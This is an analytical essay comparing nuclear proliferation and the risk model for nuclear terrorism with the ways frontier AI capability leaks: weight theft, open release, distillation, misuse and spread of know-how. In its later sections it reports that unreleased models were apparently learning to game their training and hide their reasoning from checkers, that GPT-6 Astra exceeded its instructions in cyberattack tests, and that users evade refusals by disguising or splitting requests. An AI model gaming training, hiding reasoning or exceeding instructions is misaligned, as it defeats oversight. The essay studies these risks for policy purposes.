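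Libya was already negotiating in secret with Britain and the United States. In December 2003 it renounced its weapons programmes, and it later handed over the bomb drawings, some of them in a bag from an Islamabad tailor. IAEA inspectors had also found traces of enriched uranium in Iran that pointed to second-hand Pakistani equipment. Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and said that his government had not authorised the sales. President Pervez Musharraf pardoned him the next day. Khan spent five years under house arrest, and Pakistan never let the IAEA question him. Many outside investigators doubt that anyone could have shipped centrifuges out of an army-guarded laboratory without officers knowing.

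Private dealers had broken a few states' monopoly on enrichment technology, but every confirmed customer was another state. Centrifuge designs are of little use without an enrichment plant, and even Libya, which had all the money it needed, never got one working. A terrorist group would have wanted enriched uranium instead, and there is no evidence that the dealers sold any to one.

The two kinds of leakage therefore call for different controls. Export licences, inspections and diplomatic pressure can work against a government that buys centrifuges, because it has a fixed territory and something to lose. Guards and locks at sites that hold finished material, along with police work against smugglers, are more useful against terrorists. In August 2001 two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, who were not part of Khan's network, discussed nuclear weapons with Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan,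 but investigators found no sign that they had given him any material.

Khan's designs have proved harder to recover than his hardware. Swiss investigators found electronic bomb plans, including some for a more compact weapon, on computers belonging to a family of engineers in the network. The Swiss government had the files destroyed, but nobody can be sure they were the only copies.

### Nunn-Lugar and Resolution 1540

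Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in 1991 to spend up to $400 million from the American defence budget on securing and dismantling Soviet weapons. The resulting programme, usually called Nunn-Lugar, paid for safer warhead transport, secure storage and the destruction of missiles and submarines. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had returned all their Soviet warheads to Russia by the end of 1996. Related programmes installed fences and detectors at Russian laboratories, improved their tracking of nuclear material, and paid weapons scientists to do civilian research so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

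Removing the material altogether was even better than securing it on site. In 1994 an American team packed about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium at a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan and flew it to Tennessee. Its security then no longer depended on Kazakhstan's police or politics. Security upgrades are less permanent because they need maintenance and a willing host. Russia ended most of its cooperation with the United States on nuclear security in 2014, and outsiders have known much less about conditions at its sites since.

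The UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540 in April 2004, less than three months after Khan's confession. It required every state, including those outside the nuclear treaty, to make it a crime for non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States also had to account for sensitive material, protect it and control its export.

The resolution is binding, but it requires only "appropriate effective" protection, without defining the term. A committee collects governments' reports and helps to arrange assistance, but it has no inspectors of its own. Two years later, Bunn wrote that there were still "no binding global rules" for nuclear security and that standards varied widely between countries. Some research reactors with highly enriched uranium had only a night watchman and a chain-link fence.

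### Estimating the risk

Bunn's model starts with the number of capable groups that want a bomb and the chance that each makes a serious attempt in a given year. An attempt can follow one of four routes. For each route, he multiplies the probability that a group chooses it by the probability that the attempt succeeds.

| Route | Chance a group chooses it | Chance it succeeds | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
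| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft by or with insiders | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Gift or sale by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20, so one attempt in five obtains a weapon or enough material for one. Bunn then assumes a 0.4 chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance that it delivers and detonates it. The probability that an attempt ends in an explosion is therefore

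0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056.

(The article misprints the state route's success rate as 0.5 in this sum, though its result uses the correct 0.05.)

With two groups, each having a 0.3 chance of trying in any year, the world should see 0.6 attempts a year. The yearly probability of an attack is

*p* = 1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 ≈ 0.034.

To get through ten years without an attack, the world has to avoid one in every year. If the risk stays constant and the years are independent, the probability of at least one attack is

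1 − (1 − 0.034)^10 ≈ 0.29.

Bunn calls the inputs one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. The rate of attempts is an obvious one to change. He counts three to six known attempts in the previous fifteen years, which implies a 10 to 20% chance per group per year, but he uses 30% because he assumes others went undetected. With the known attempts alone, the ten-year risk falls to between 11 and 21%.

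He also uses the model to compare policies. Better security that halves the success rate of thefts, cuts black-market success by 40% and discourages a fifth of attempts would reduce the ten-year risk from 29% to 14%. He calculates that a hypothetical counterterrorism campaign would reduce it to 9.4%, but the correct figure is about 15%, because he used the yearly risk of 3.4% instead of the 5.6% risk per attempt. The two policies therefore reduce the risk by about the same amount.

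John Mueller, an American political scientist, thinks the danger is far smaller. He lists about twenty obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome, including finding material, avoiding police stings, recruiting skilled people who keep quiet, building a device that works and moving it to its target. If the group had an even chance at each, its chance of overcoming all twenty would be 0.5^20, or about one in a million. If it had a one in three chance at each, its overall chance would be less than one in three billion.

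Mueller also doubts that terrorists have tried very hard. In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), he cites a computer seized in Afghanistan in 2001, which indicated that al-Qaeda's budget for research on weapons of mass destruction was about $2,000 to $4,000, nearly all of it for primitive chemical work.

Bunn agrees with Mueller that states are very unlikely to give terrorists a bomb and that the black market is treacherous. They disagree mainly about what a group could do once it has the material. *The Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn 2008), testimony to the US Senate, cites a scenario in which 19 people build a crude bomb in about a year. Bunn's 5.6% chance of success per attempt would mean a chance of about 87% of overcoming each of Mueller's twenty obstacles. Nobody has good evidence for either 87% or Mueller's 50%, and even a small difference at each obstacle greatly changes the result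 over twenty. Mueller's method probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the obstacles are not independent. A group with enough money and discipline to overcome ten of them is better placed than most to overcome the rest, and it can sometimes try again after a failure.

Twenty years without an attack support Mueller's view only weakly, because even if the risk had stayed at 3.4% a year since 2006, there would have been an even chance of no attack by now. The same record is much stronger evidence against the highest estimates. The physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 87% for the ten years from 2007, which left a 13% chance of no explosion, the outcome that occurred.

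### Why there has been no attack

Luck has clearly played some part. Police found the Luch uranium while looking for something else, and a dog helped to drive off the raiders at Pelindaba. But a thief who gets past the guards must still build a bomb, and on Bunn's figures a group with the material would fail 72% of the time. Luck also becomes less reliable as attempts increase. Bunn's 29% estimate is based on six expected attempts in ten years, and sixty attempts with the same odds would raise it to 97%. If luck explains much of the record, a technology that doesn't require a scarce material would be very dangerous, because many more people could try to misuse it.

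Few groups have wanted a nuclear bomb. Bunn, in *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism*, names al-Qaeda, groups in the North Caucasus and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as the only terrorists known to have sought one. Most armed groups can pursue their aims with guns and ordinary explosives, and killing a whole city would lose them supporters. This restraint might carry over to another technology if it were useful only for mass killing, but it would be much weaker if the technology also helped people steal or extort money. Demand is also low partly because a bomb is hard to get. Bunn expects many groups to try when they see a good chance of success, so an easier route would attract some that now stay away.

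The scarcity of fissile material is the best-supported explanation for why non-state actors have not built a nuclear bomb. Khan's network comes closest to an experiment, because it spread designs and know-how widely while fissile material stayed hard to get. Even governments that had the designs needed industrial plants and years of work to make the material, and Libya failed. The post-Soviet smugglers had real material, but too little for a bomb. When a technology consists mainly of information, a thief who copies the right file may need only the skill to use it and a machine to run it on.

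## How AI capability can leak, and how fast

An AI model consists mainly of information, so it can leak in more ways than enriched uranium can. A thief can copy the weights, or the developer can publish them. A rival can train its own model on the original model's answers, and a criminal can open an account. Employees can also pass on what they know about building models. These channels differ in how much capability leaks and whether anyone can reverse the leak.

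### Theft of the weights

Whoever steals a model's weights gets everything the model can do, without the developer's monitoring. According to RAND (2024), an American research organisation, the thief also needs only the model's architecture, meaning how the weights fit together, and enough computing power to run it. A skilled thief might infer the architecture from the weights file. RAND put the running cost below half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

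RAND's researchers interviewed 32 specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Many are ordinary hacking, such as cracking passwords or exploiting outdated software. Others involve bribing an employee, getting an agent hired, or plugging in a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The list also includes armed break-ins and military takeover. The specialists judged eight of the methods feasible for states but not for criminals, terrorists or insiders. Their estimates assumed a target with only basic security, and RAND warned that they might understate the threat, because most of the state attacks its interviewees knew of had never become public.

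The study defined five levels of security by the attackers that each should usually stop:

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort |
| 3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

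Level 4 includes hardware that limits how fast data can leave the machines holding the weights. A one-terabyte file would take a little over two hours to transfer at one gigabit per second, but three months at one megabit per second, which gives the defenders time to notice. The slower connection can still carry about 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough for several hundred conversations at once. The limit does not prevent an insider from physically removing the drives.

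The 2026 newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies' security at roughly level 3. If that is right, they can usually keep out criminals and terrorists but not a determined state, so the first thief is most likely to be a state. Outsiders can hardly check the estimate, because companies keep the details of their defences secret. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found that 11 companies' policies cover the security of model weights, but a policy only records what a company intends. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a commentary that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, noted that only Anthropic aimed to protect its weights from states, and judged that it was not on track to do so in time. Anthropic has since delayed the main training run of a recent model to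 strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

The two leaks of weights that RAND cites seem to have come from people the developers had trusted with a copy, and neither required a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for it. Within about a week someone had posted the files for anyone to download, and Meta's takedown requests could not remove every copy. In January 2024 a compressed copy of a model by the French company Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. RAND treats one of these as a clear case of a leading model leaking irreversibly and the other as arguable.

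There is still no public confirmation that anyone has stolen the weights of a leading closed model. This is only mildly reassuring, because state hackers often stay inside a network undetected for years, and stealing a file by copying it leaves the original in place.

### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Running the model still takes hardware and some skill, but less of both each year. In August 2025 the research institute Epoch AI found that a single high-end gaming graphics card, costing about $2,500, could run open models as good as the best models in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier.

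Publishing a model is deliberate, so its developer wouldn't consider it leakage. It is still leakage if the publisher copied the capability from a company that meant to keep it private, or if a government was trying to keep the capability from spreading. Nobody can undo the publication in either case. RAND points out that guarding a particular copy of a model has no value once anyone can download the model.

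Researchers and small firms benefit greatly from open models, and most people who download them do nothing harmful. But the developer can decide only once whether to release a model, and that decision applies to all users for as long as copies exist. If someone finds a dangerous use six months later, the developer can remove that capability only from the next version.

### Distillation through a company's service

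RAND also counted distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model, among its 38 methods. A rival needs a reasonably good model to start from, chips to train it, and enough accounts to collect the answers. It ends up with its own weights, which the other company cannot recall, though the copy is usually weaker than the original outside the subjects the rival asked about.

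In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI had said a year earlier that it saw signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. Anthropic based its attribution on internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and said that industry partners had corroborated some of it. It did not publish these records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic also competes with these companies and advocates tighter limits on chip sales to China, which gives it a reason to stress the threat.

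Even if the attribution is correct, the numbers measure only how many queries the rivals made. Anthropic linked DeepSeek to about 150,000 exchanges, far fewer than the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil its own R1 model. It linked MiniMax to about 13 million, which is a more plausible basis for copying a broad set of skills. How much any of the three models improved as a result is unknown.

Limits on individual accounts do little to stop such a campaign. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, no more than a busy customer might have. The company has to notice early that many accounts are behaving alike, because closing them does not retrieve the answers they have already collected.

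Companies also try to hide their models' reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes out before it answers, because a student model learns more from these than from the answers alone. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security firm Xint had found a flaw in how OpenAI's service compacts long conversations. The flaw let Xint's researchers move reasoning traces from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Xint demonstrated a possible attack, not an actual theft by a rival, despite the word "stolen" in the headline. *AI #192*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, lists the flaw as fixed.

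### Misuse of lawful access

Most people who want help from a frontier model don't need to steal or copy it. They can open an account or use someone else's, and if the model refuses a request, they can disguise it or split it into harmless-looking parts. Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger than Existential Risk* mentions a threat report Anthropic published in September 2026 on bad actors' attempts to misuse Claude. Anthropic can write such reports because the requests pass through its own machines. The reports are good evidence that misuse occurs, but they can include only the cases Anthropic noticed.

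The user gets only answers, and needs enough skill to act on them. This channel is the easiest to close after a leak, because the company can cut the user off and fix the weakness that let the requests through. The user still keeps any code or instructions already received.

### The spread of know-how

Knowledge of how to build models is harder to guard than the models themselves. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, examined the techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. It drew on 20 experts and listed 44 ways these techniques can leak. Weights can be kept on a few locked-down servers, but techniques are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. Some of the most valuable are short enough to leak through an overheard phone call. The experts thought informants and careless employees were a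 serious risk whatever the attacker's resources.

The best-documented theft is by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a federal jury in San Francisco convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and data centres while working with technology companies in China. Nobody has tested the companies' accusations about distillation as the jury tested this evidence. Other cases are less well documented. A hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. In autumn 2026, thezvi writes, security testers used flaws in other companies' software to reach Anthropic's Slack, the messaging service its staff use for much of their work. A spy could presumably have used the same flaws.

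Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it. They cite DeepSeek to show that good techniques can partly make up for weaker hardware, since its models reportedly rivalled leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. But DeepSeek still had large resources. The $5.6 million it reported for the final training run of its V3 model excluded earlier research, and analysts estimated its total spending on servers at around $1.6 billion. For a company of that size, a good technique can be worth more than any single model because it improves every later one.

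Criminals and terrorists have more to gain from cheap methods of improving an existing model. A small team could make an open-weight model more capable through further training, better prompts or software that lets it use tools, without training a model from scratch. Nobody can make people forget such a method, and it stays useful until a better one replaces it.

### How a capability could pass on

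Most known and alleged recipients of stolen AI capabilities have been companies, some of which may have state backing. No public evidence shows that a terrorist group has stolen or distilled a frontier model. Similarly, the Khan network's only confirmed customers were governments. But a company that has copied a model can pass it on far more easily than Libya could have passed on an enrichment plant.

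The simplest way for an AI capability to leak is for a developer to publish a model's weights, as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax have all done with major models. If one of them distils an ability from a closed American model and then publishes its own, a criminal gang can download that ability, even if nobody intended to help the gang. An official or engineer could also sell a copy privately, or a government could give one to an armed group it supports. States have usually been wary of giving terrorists nuclear weapons because they could not control the result and investigators might trace the material back to them. A copied model is less likely to be traced, and a government may think the harm will be small.

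More holders also means more places to steal from. Suppose each holder of a secret model has a 5% chance of losing it in a given year, independently of the others. With one holder, the yearly chance of a leak is 5%. With *n* holders it is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*n*,

which is about 23% for five holders and 40% for ten. The 5% is only an illustration, and the real chances are neither equal nor independent. But the calculation explains why a theft by a state matters even if that state has no wish to share. Its own security may be worse than the victim's, and its staff may be easier to bribe.

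### Restricted release

Some companies have responded by limiting who can use their models' most dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so that defenders could find and repair flaws before attackers had an equally good tool. Companies normally sell the models they spend so much to build, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), published later that month, counted one developer's refusal to release a model among the notable events of the previous 60 days. Newcomer, citing The Information, writes that the Mythos announcement set off a scramble for AI security tools.

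According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group of users got past the restrictions on Mythos Preview on the first day, through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. The group was reportedly able to use the model, which Anthropic could stop, and there is no report that it obtained the weights. Still, this was the same kind of failure as the LLaMA and Mistral leaks. Each additional partner makes the restricted model more useful to defenders but also gives intruders another way in.

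OpenAI used a different design for GPT-6 Astra, which it began to release in September 2026. Astra was the first model it had classed as "Critical" for cyber risk, the highest level in its safety framework. Customers could use the public version for most purposes, but it refused advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers had the full cyber functions. This design lets ordinary users keep a useful product, but it also puts the dangerous ability in a model that millions of people use, behind refusals and filters that someone may learn to evade. Neither design would work if someone stole the weights, because the thief could run the model without the filters and train away the refusals.

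In November 2026 Axios reported on unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Some wanted to stop training new models. Business Today reports that another option was to offer the models only through business, scientific and mathematical applications. The sources were anonymous, and the companies did not confirm their account of the models' behaviour. The sources' main worry was that the models were learning to game their training and hide their reasoning from the people checking them, not that the models would leak.

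Keeping a powerful model internal would reduce misuse and distillation, because outsiders could not query it. It would not protect the weights from spies and would make them a more attractive target, since a thief would gain an ability that no customer could buy. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

### How long a restriction lasts

Even perfect security around a model gives only temporary protection, because other developers keep working toward the same capabilities. The time open-weight models take to match the best closed ones gives one estimate of the lead time. In October 2025, Epoch AI measured this lag with an index that combines many benchmarks and found an average of about three months. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, gave a range of four to eight months. A year earlier,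 Epoch had found lags of 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark, so the gap seems to have narrowed.

If banks need nine months to make their repairs, a three-month lead leaves them exposed for six months and an eight-month lead for one. But these averages come from general tests, which include few of the skills that matter most for security. Open-weight developers may also tune their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the lead look shorter than it is. The measurements usually start when a closed model becomes public, so they leave out any months it spent in restricted or internal use beforehand. The lead also depends on a few companies continuing to publish their models, and it would grow quickly if they stopped.

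In that case, a group would have to train its own model, and the cost of doing so becomes the barrier. Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls by a factor *r* each year. If it starts at *C*₀, then after *t* years it is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ / *r*^*t*,

and the time until it reaches a lower cost *C* is

*t* = ln(*C*₀/*C*) / ln *r*.

Almost no criminal group could afford to train a model that costs $100 million, but many could raise $100,000. If the training cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the 1,000-fold drop to $100,000 takes ln(1000)/ln(*r*) years.

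| Yearly fall in cost, *r* | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1.8 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 |
| 6 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 3.0 |

The best-known estimate of *r* comes from language models released between 2012 and 2023. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite it as showing that the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This gives *r* = 2^(12/8), or about 2.8 a year, which they round to three. The original researchers gave a range of 5 to 14 months per halving, which corresponds to *r* between 5.3 and 1.8 and a wait of about 4 to 12 years. A dollar also buys roughly 30% more computing power each year. With both effects, *r* is about 3.7 and the wait is 5.3 years.

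DeepSeek's V3 model provides a rough check on *r*. It was released 21 months after GPT-4 and was at least as capable on most tests, and its stated training cost was about one-fourteenth of the $78 million reported for GPT-4. This implies an *r* of about 4.5. The two cost figures come from different sources and probably count different things, so the result supports only the general size of *r*.

Higher values usually describe the price of using a model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance had fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that came from competition between sellers, and the paper estimates that better algorithms alone account for a factor of about three a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that most of the measured gains in training efficiency appear only at very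 large scale, and that progress for small models has been much slower. A group with $100,000 trains at small scale, so the last part of the fall from $100 million may take longer than a constant *r* suggests.

The formula also leaves out the salaries of skilled staff, the cost of data and failed experiments, and the difficulty of buying or renting chips without attracting attention, all of which lengthen the wait. Its largest omission shortens the wait, because hardly any group needs to train a frontier model itself while others leak or publish theirs. On the 2025 figures, an open-weight developer would release a comparable model for free in less than a year, when training one at *r* = 3 would still cost more than $33 million. The formula is therefore better read as an estimate of how long containment could last if every other channel were closed.

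### AI compared with fissile material

The most important difference between an AI model's weights and highly enriched uranium is that weights can be copied, and most of the other differences follow from this. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original, then make a thousand more copies by the evening. Stealing a kilogram of uranium leaves a gap in the inventory, and to get a second kilogram someone has to run an enrichment plant or steal again.

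Inspectors can track uranium by weighing it and comparing the result with the records, but nobody can take a similar inventory of AI model files. A developer may be able to recognise its own model from its answers, but only after finding someone who is using it, and that does not reveal how many other copies exist.

Highly enriched uranium and leaked AI models are both difficult to detect. The uranium gives off little radiation, and a layer of lead can hide it from many detectors, but the plants that produce it are large and leave chemical traces. Training a frontier model also requires a large site, with a power supply that satellites and electricity companies can see. Running a leaked copy requires only one server, which looks like any other.

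Ownership affects who decides whether a capability spreads. Governments control nearly all weapons-usable nuclear material, whereas a company deciding whether to release a frontier model may have to consider its competitors, investors and share price.

Restrictions on AI interfere with many more legitimate uses than restrictions on highly enriched uranium, which very few civilians need. Operators have converted many research reactors to uranium below 20% enrichment, which can do most of the same work and is far less useful for a bomb. AI has no such clear dividing line, since the same skill can help to repair a bank's software or break into it.

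AI most closely resembles nuclear technology in its dependence on chips, which, like uranium, are physical objects that come from few suppliers. But every new bomb needs more uranium or plutonium, whereas a model needs a very large number of chips only once, for training. Controlling chips can delay the next frontier model and limit how many copies of a leaked model a group can run at once, but it can hardly stop a gang from running one copy.

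*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, includes several of these differences. Critics in *Foreign Affairs*, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and other publications have used these differences to argue against an IAEA for AI. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) makes a narrower comparison, that AI resembles nuclear technology in its possible consequences but not in its physics. Makrehchi thinks AI's barriers to entry are so much lower that treaties on the nuclear model may be too slow.

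Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, replies that an analogy can be useful without close similarity. The nuclear analogy supplies concepts, such as deterrence and arms-race stability, for describing both how AI resembles nuclear technology and how it differs. It also offers warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord, in a work Hatz reviews, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. He concludes that even a laboratory guarded as closely as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas, and that rivals would stay close behind. Finally, the history shows that governments once seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under an international body, so equally bold proposals for AI are at least thinkable.

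This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the differences make the comparison worthless. It is a weaker defence of how politicians and executives use the comparison, because they often want a template, such as an inspectorate or a licence, and a template depends on AI and nuclear technology being similar. Hatz's method also favours her conclusion, because she included only works that use a nuclear case or theory to make recommendations about AI, and nearly all of their authors had already found the comparison worth making.

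Some of the works she reviews partly defend a template. Mauricio Baker, writing about arms-control inspections, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty might be no harder than some tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods in advance. Girish Sastry and colleagues also favour controls on computing hardware, but concede that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

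Fissile material is a reasonably good comparison for the question of who can build the next frontier model, but nuclear secrets are a better comparison for a model that has already leaked. When Soviet spies and Khan's associates spread bomb designs, governments could still rely on the scarcity of uranium and plutonium to limit who could build a bomb. If a model's weights leak, governments have no second barrier as strong.

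## How leakage to non-state actors could destabilise a state

Destabilisation means damage to a state's ability to govern, keep order or be obeyed. Deaths and financial losses often come with it, but a leaked capability could be used to kill or rob many people without threatening their government. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and no state has fallen because of them. A coup can end a political order overnight with little violence.

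### What it takes to weaken a state

In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined the state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. This means that the state decides whose force is lawful, and that most people accept its decision and expect it to act against those who don't. A state can hold this monopoly even though criminals use force in every country.

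A small group with leaked AI could destabilise a state in several ways. If the police and army cannot stop the group, people may turn to a militia or a gang for protection. The group could disable systems the government relies on, such as tax collection, benefit payments, court records and emergency calls. It could also convince people that their government is lying to them or cannot protect them, so that they stop doing what it asks. Suleyman describes a "grand bargain" in which citizens accept a powerful state because it gives them security and a better life, and he thinks new technologies put that bargain at risk.

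*The Coming Wave* has a chapter on "fragility amplifiers", its term for technologies that worsen the weaknesses a state already has. Its examples include cyberattacks, armed drones, faked videos, accidents in biological laboratories and the loss of jobs to automation. The term fits because the same attack should do far more damage to a state that is already weak. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, with perhaps 1,500 fighters and no significant new technology. A much larger Iraqi garrison fled. Its units had poor leaders, and many residents distrusted the government in Baghdad. By contrast, the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, according to the World Health Organization, but no state collapsed because of it.

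A leaked capability could destabilise a stronger state than Iraq was in 2014 only if it greatly increased what a small group can do. The state would also have to fail to deter, identify or block the group in time, and the damage would have to reach the government itself.

### What AI adds to a small group

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had far more resources than most terrorist groups, but its biological attacks killed no one, as far as investigators know. In the early 1990s it had some 10,000 members in Japan, hundreds of millions of dollars by most estimates, and its own scientists, including a virologist and a skilled chemist. Its biologists spent years trying to make botulinum toxin and anthrax, and sprayed the results in and around Tokyo. Their anthrax was a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

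The cult had more success with sarin, a nerve agent, which it used to kill eight people in Matsumoto in 1994. But the factory it built to make sarin by the tonne never worked properly. On 20 March 1995 five members released a hastily made, impure batch on the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people died, a fourteenth died of her injuries in 2020, and more than 5,000 sought treatment. The trains were heading for Kasumigaseki, the district of Japan's ministries and police headquarters, and the cult apparently hoped to disrupt a police raid it knew was coming. The police still raided its compounds two days later.

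Aum's biologists had money and textbooks but made practical mistakes that an AI adviser might have caught. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helps with laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or AI models. The participants attempted tasks that together resembled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the workflow, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

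The trial is the best available evidence on uplift in biology, meaning what AI adds to the best means available without it, and its main result showed none. But only nine people finished across both groups, so the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about nine percentage points worse with AI to six points better, and six points would nearly double the success rate. The AI group also did slightly better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis of the pooled results estimated about a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, though the plausible range included no improvement. Small gains can multiply over a long procedure. Someone who is 1.4 times as likely to succeed at each of three independent steps is about 2.7 times as likely to complete all three.

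The trial used models from mid-2025, and nobody had published a comparable trial of newer ones by October 2026. The participants were also novices, so the result is a poor guide to what trained scientists like Aum's could do with AI.

Knowledge matters less for nuclear weapons. In 2025 the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, a research institute, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, held workshops for specialists in nuclear security and AI. The specialists most feared theft of weapons-usable material and sabotage that releases a lot of radiation from a nuclear plant. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), they thought AI might help attackers piece together a site's layout from scattered public documents, plan a way past its defences, or deceive its staff with convincing messages. They saw AI as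 accelerating existing threats, and concluded that an attacker's main obstacle was still access to the material. A saboteur would avoid part of that obstacle, since damaging a plant does not require removing material or building a bomb.

Few AI developers can test these risks properly, because much of the relevant information is classified. A report from the same consultations, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025), concludes that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work to reduce the risk. This may well be right, since that community guards the material, but the conclusion also suits the AI companies whose forum supported the report.

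The evidence of uplift is much stronger in hacking, which needs no laboratory or rare material. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a company network, a 32-step attack that the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, but the network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

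In September the institute described tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters switched off, as a thief with the weights could run it. The Next Web reported that Astra completed a simulated attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. Nobody had asked Astra to attack those targets, so the figures reflect its tendency to exceed its instructions as well as its skill.

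Criminals have found practical uses for weaker models. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a shift from early experiments to "industrial-scale" use. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a case from that report in which a criminal group used AI to write a program that got past two-factor authentication in a popular system administration tool, using a flaw the tool's makers did not know about. The group planned to attack many targets at once but, like Aum, lacked the competence to use its weapon well, and its own errors probably spoiled the plan.

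So far, AI has done more to increase the speed and number of attacks than to create new methods. Wilson's *What happened in Black October?* quotes Adam Meyers of the American security firm CrowdStrike as saying that AI "hasn't come up with new attack paths". But unskilled people can now attempt attacks that once required a professional, and a police force that can handle a dozen capable gangs may not be able to handle a thousand.

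### Deterring, identifying and blocking an attacker

If attackers weigh costs against gains, the threat of punishment deters them when

*p* × *C* > *B*,

where *p* is the chance that the victim can identify and reach the attacker, *C* is the cost of the punishment to the attacker and *B* is what the attacker expects to gain. Take a gang that hopes to make $10 million and would give $50 million to avoid prison. The threat deters it only if it sees more than a one in five chance of capture. If it lives in a country that refuses to extradite its citizens, the chance may be nearer one in a hundred. Someone willing to die for a cause may not count the punishment as a cost at all.

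A nuclear missile can be traced to its launch site, so *p* is close to 1 for a state that launches one. The writer Robert Wright (2026), in *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one*, observes that cyberattacks "don't generally have a clear return address", so nobody can count on deterrence. But investigators often identify the attacker eventually, by comparing the code with that of earlier attacks, tracing the servers and the money, and studying the language of any comments in the code and the hours when the attackers are active.

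An attacker can plant most of these clues to mislead investigators. In February 2018 a computer virus disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Some of its code pointed to North Korea, but researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky showed that somebody had forged a key part of this evidence. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

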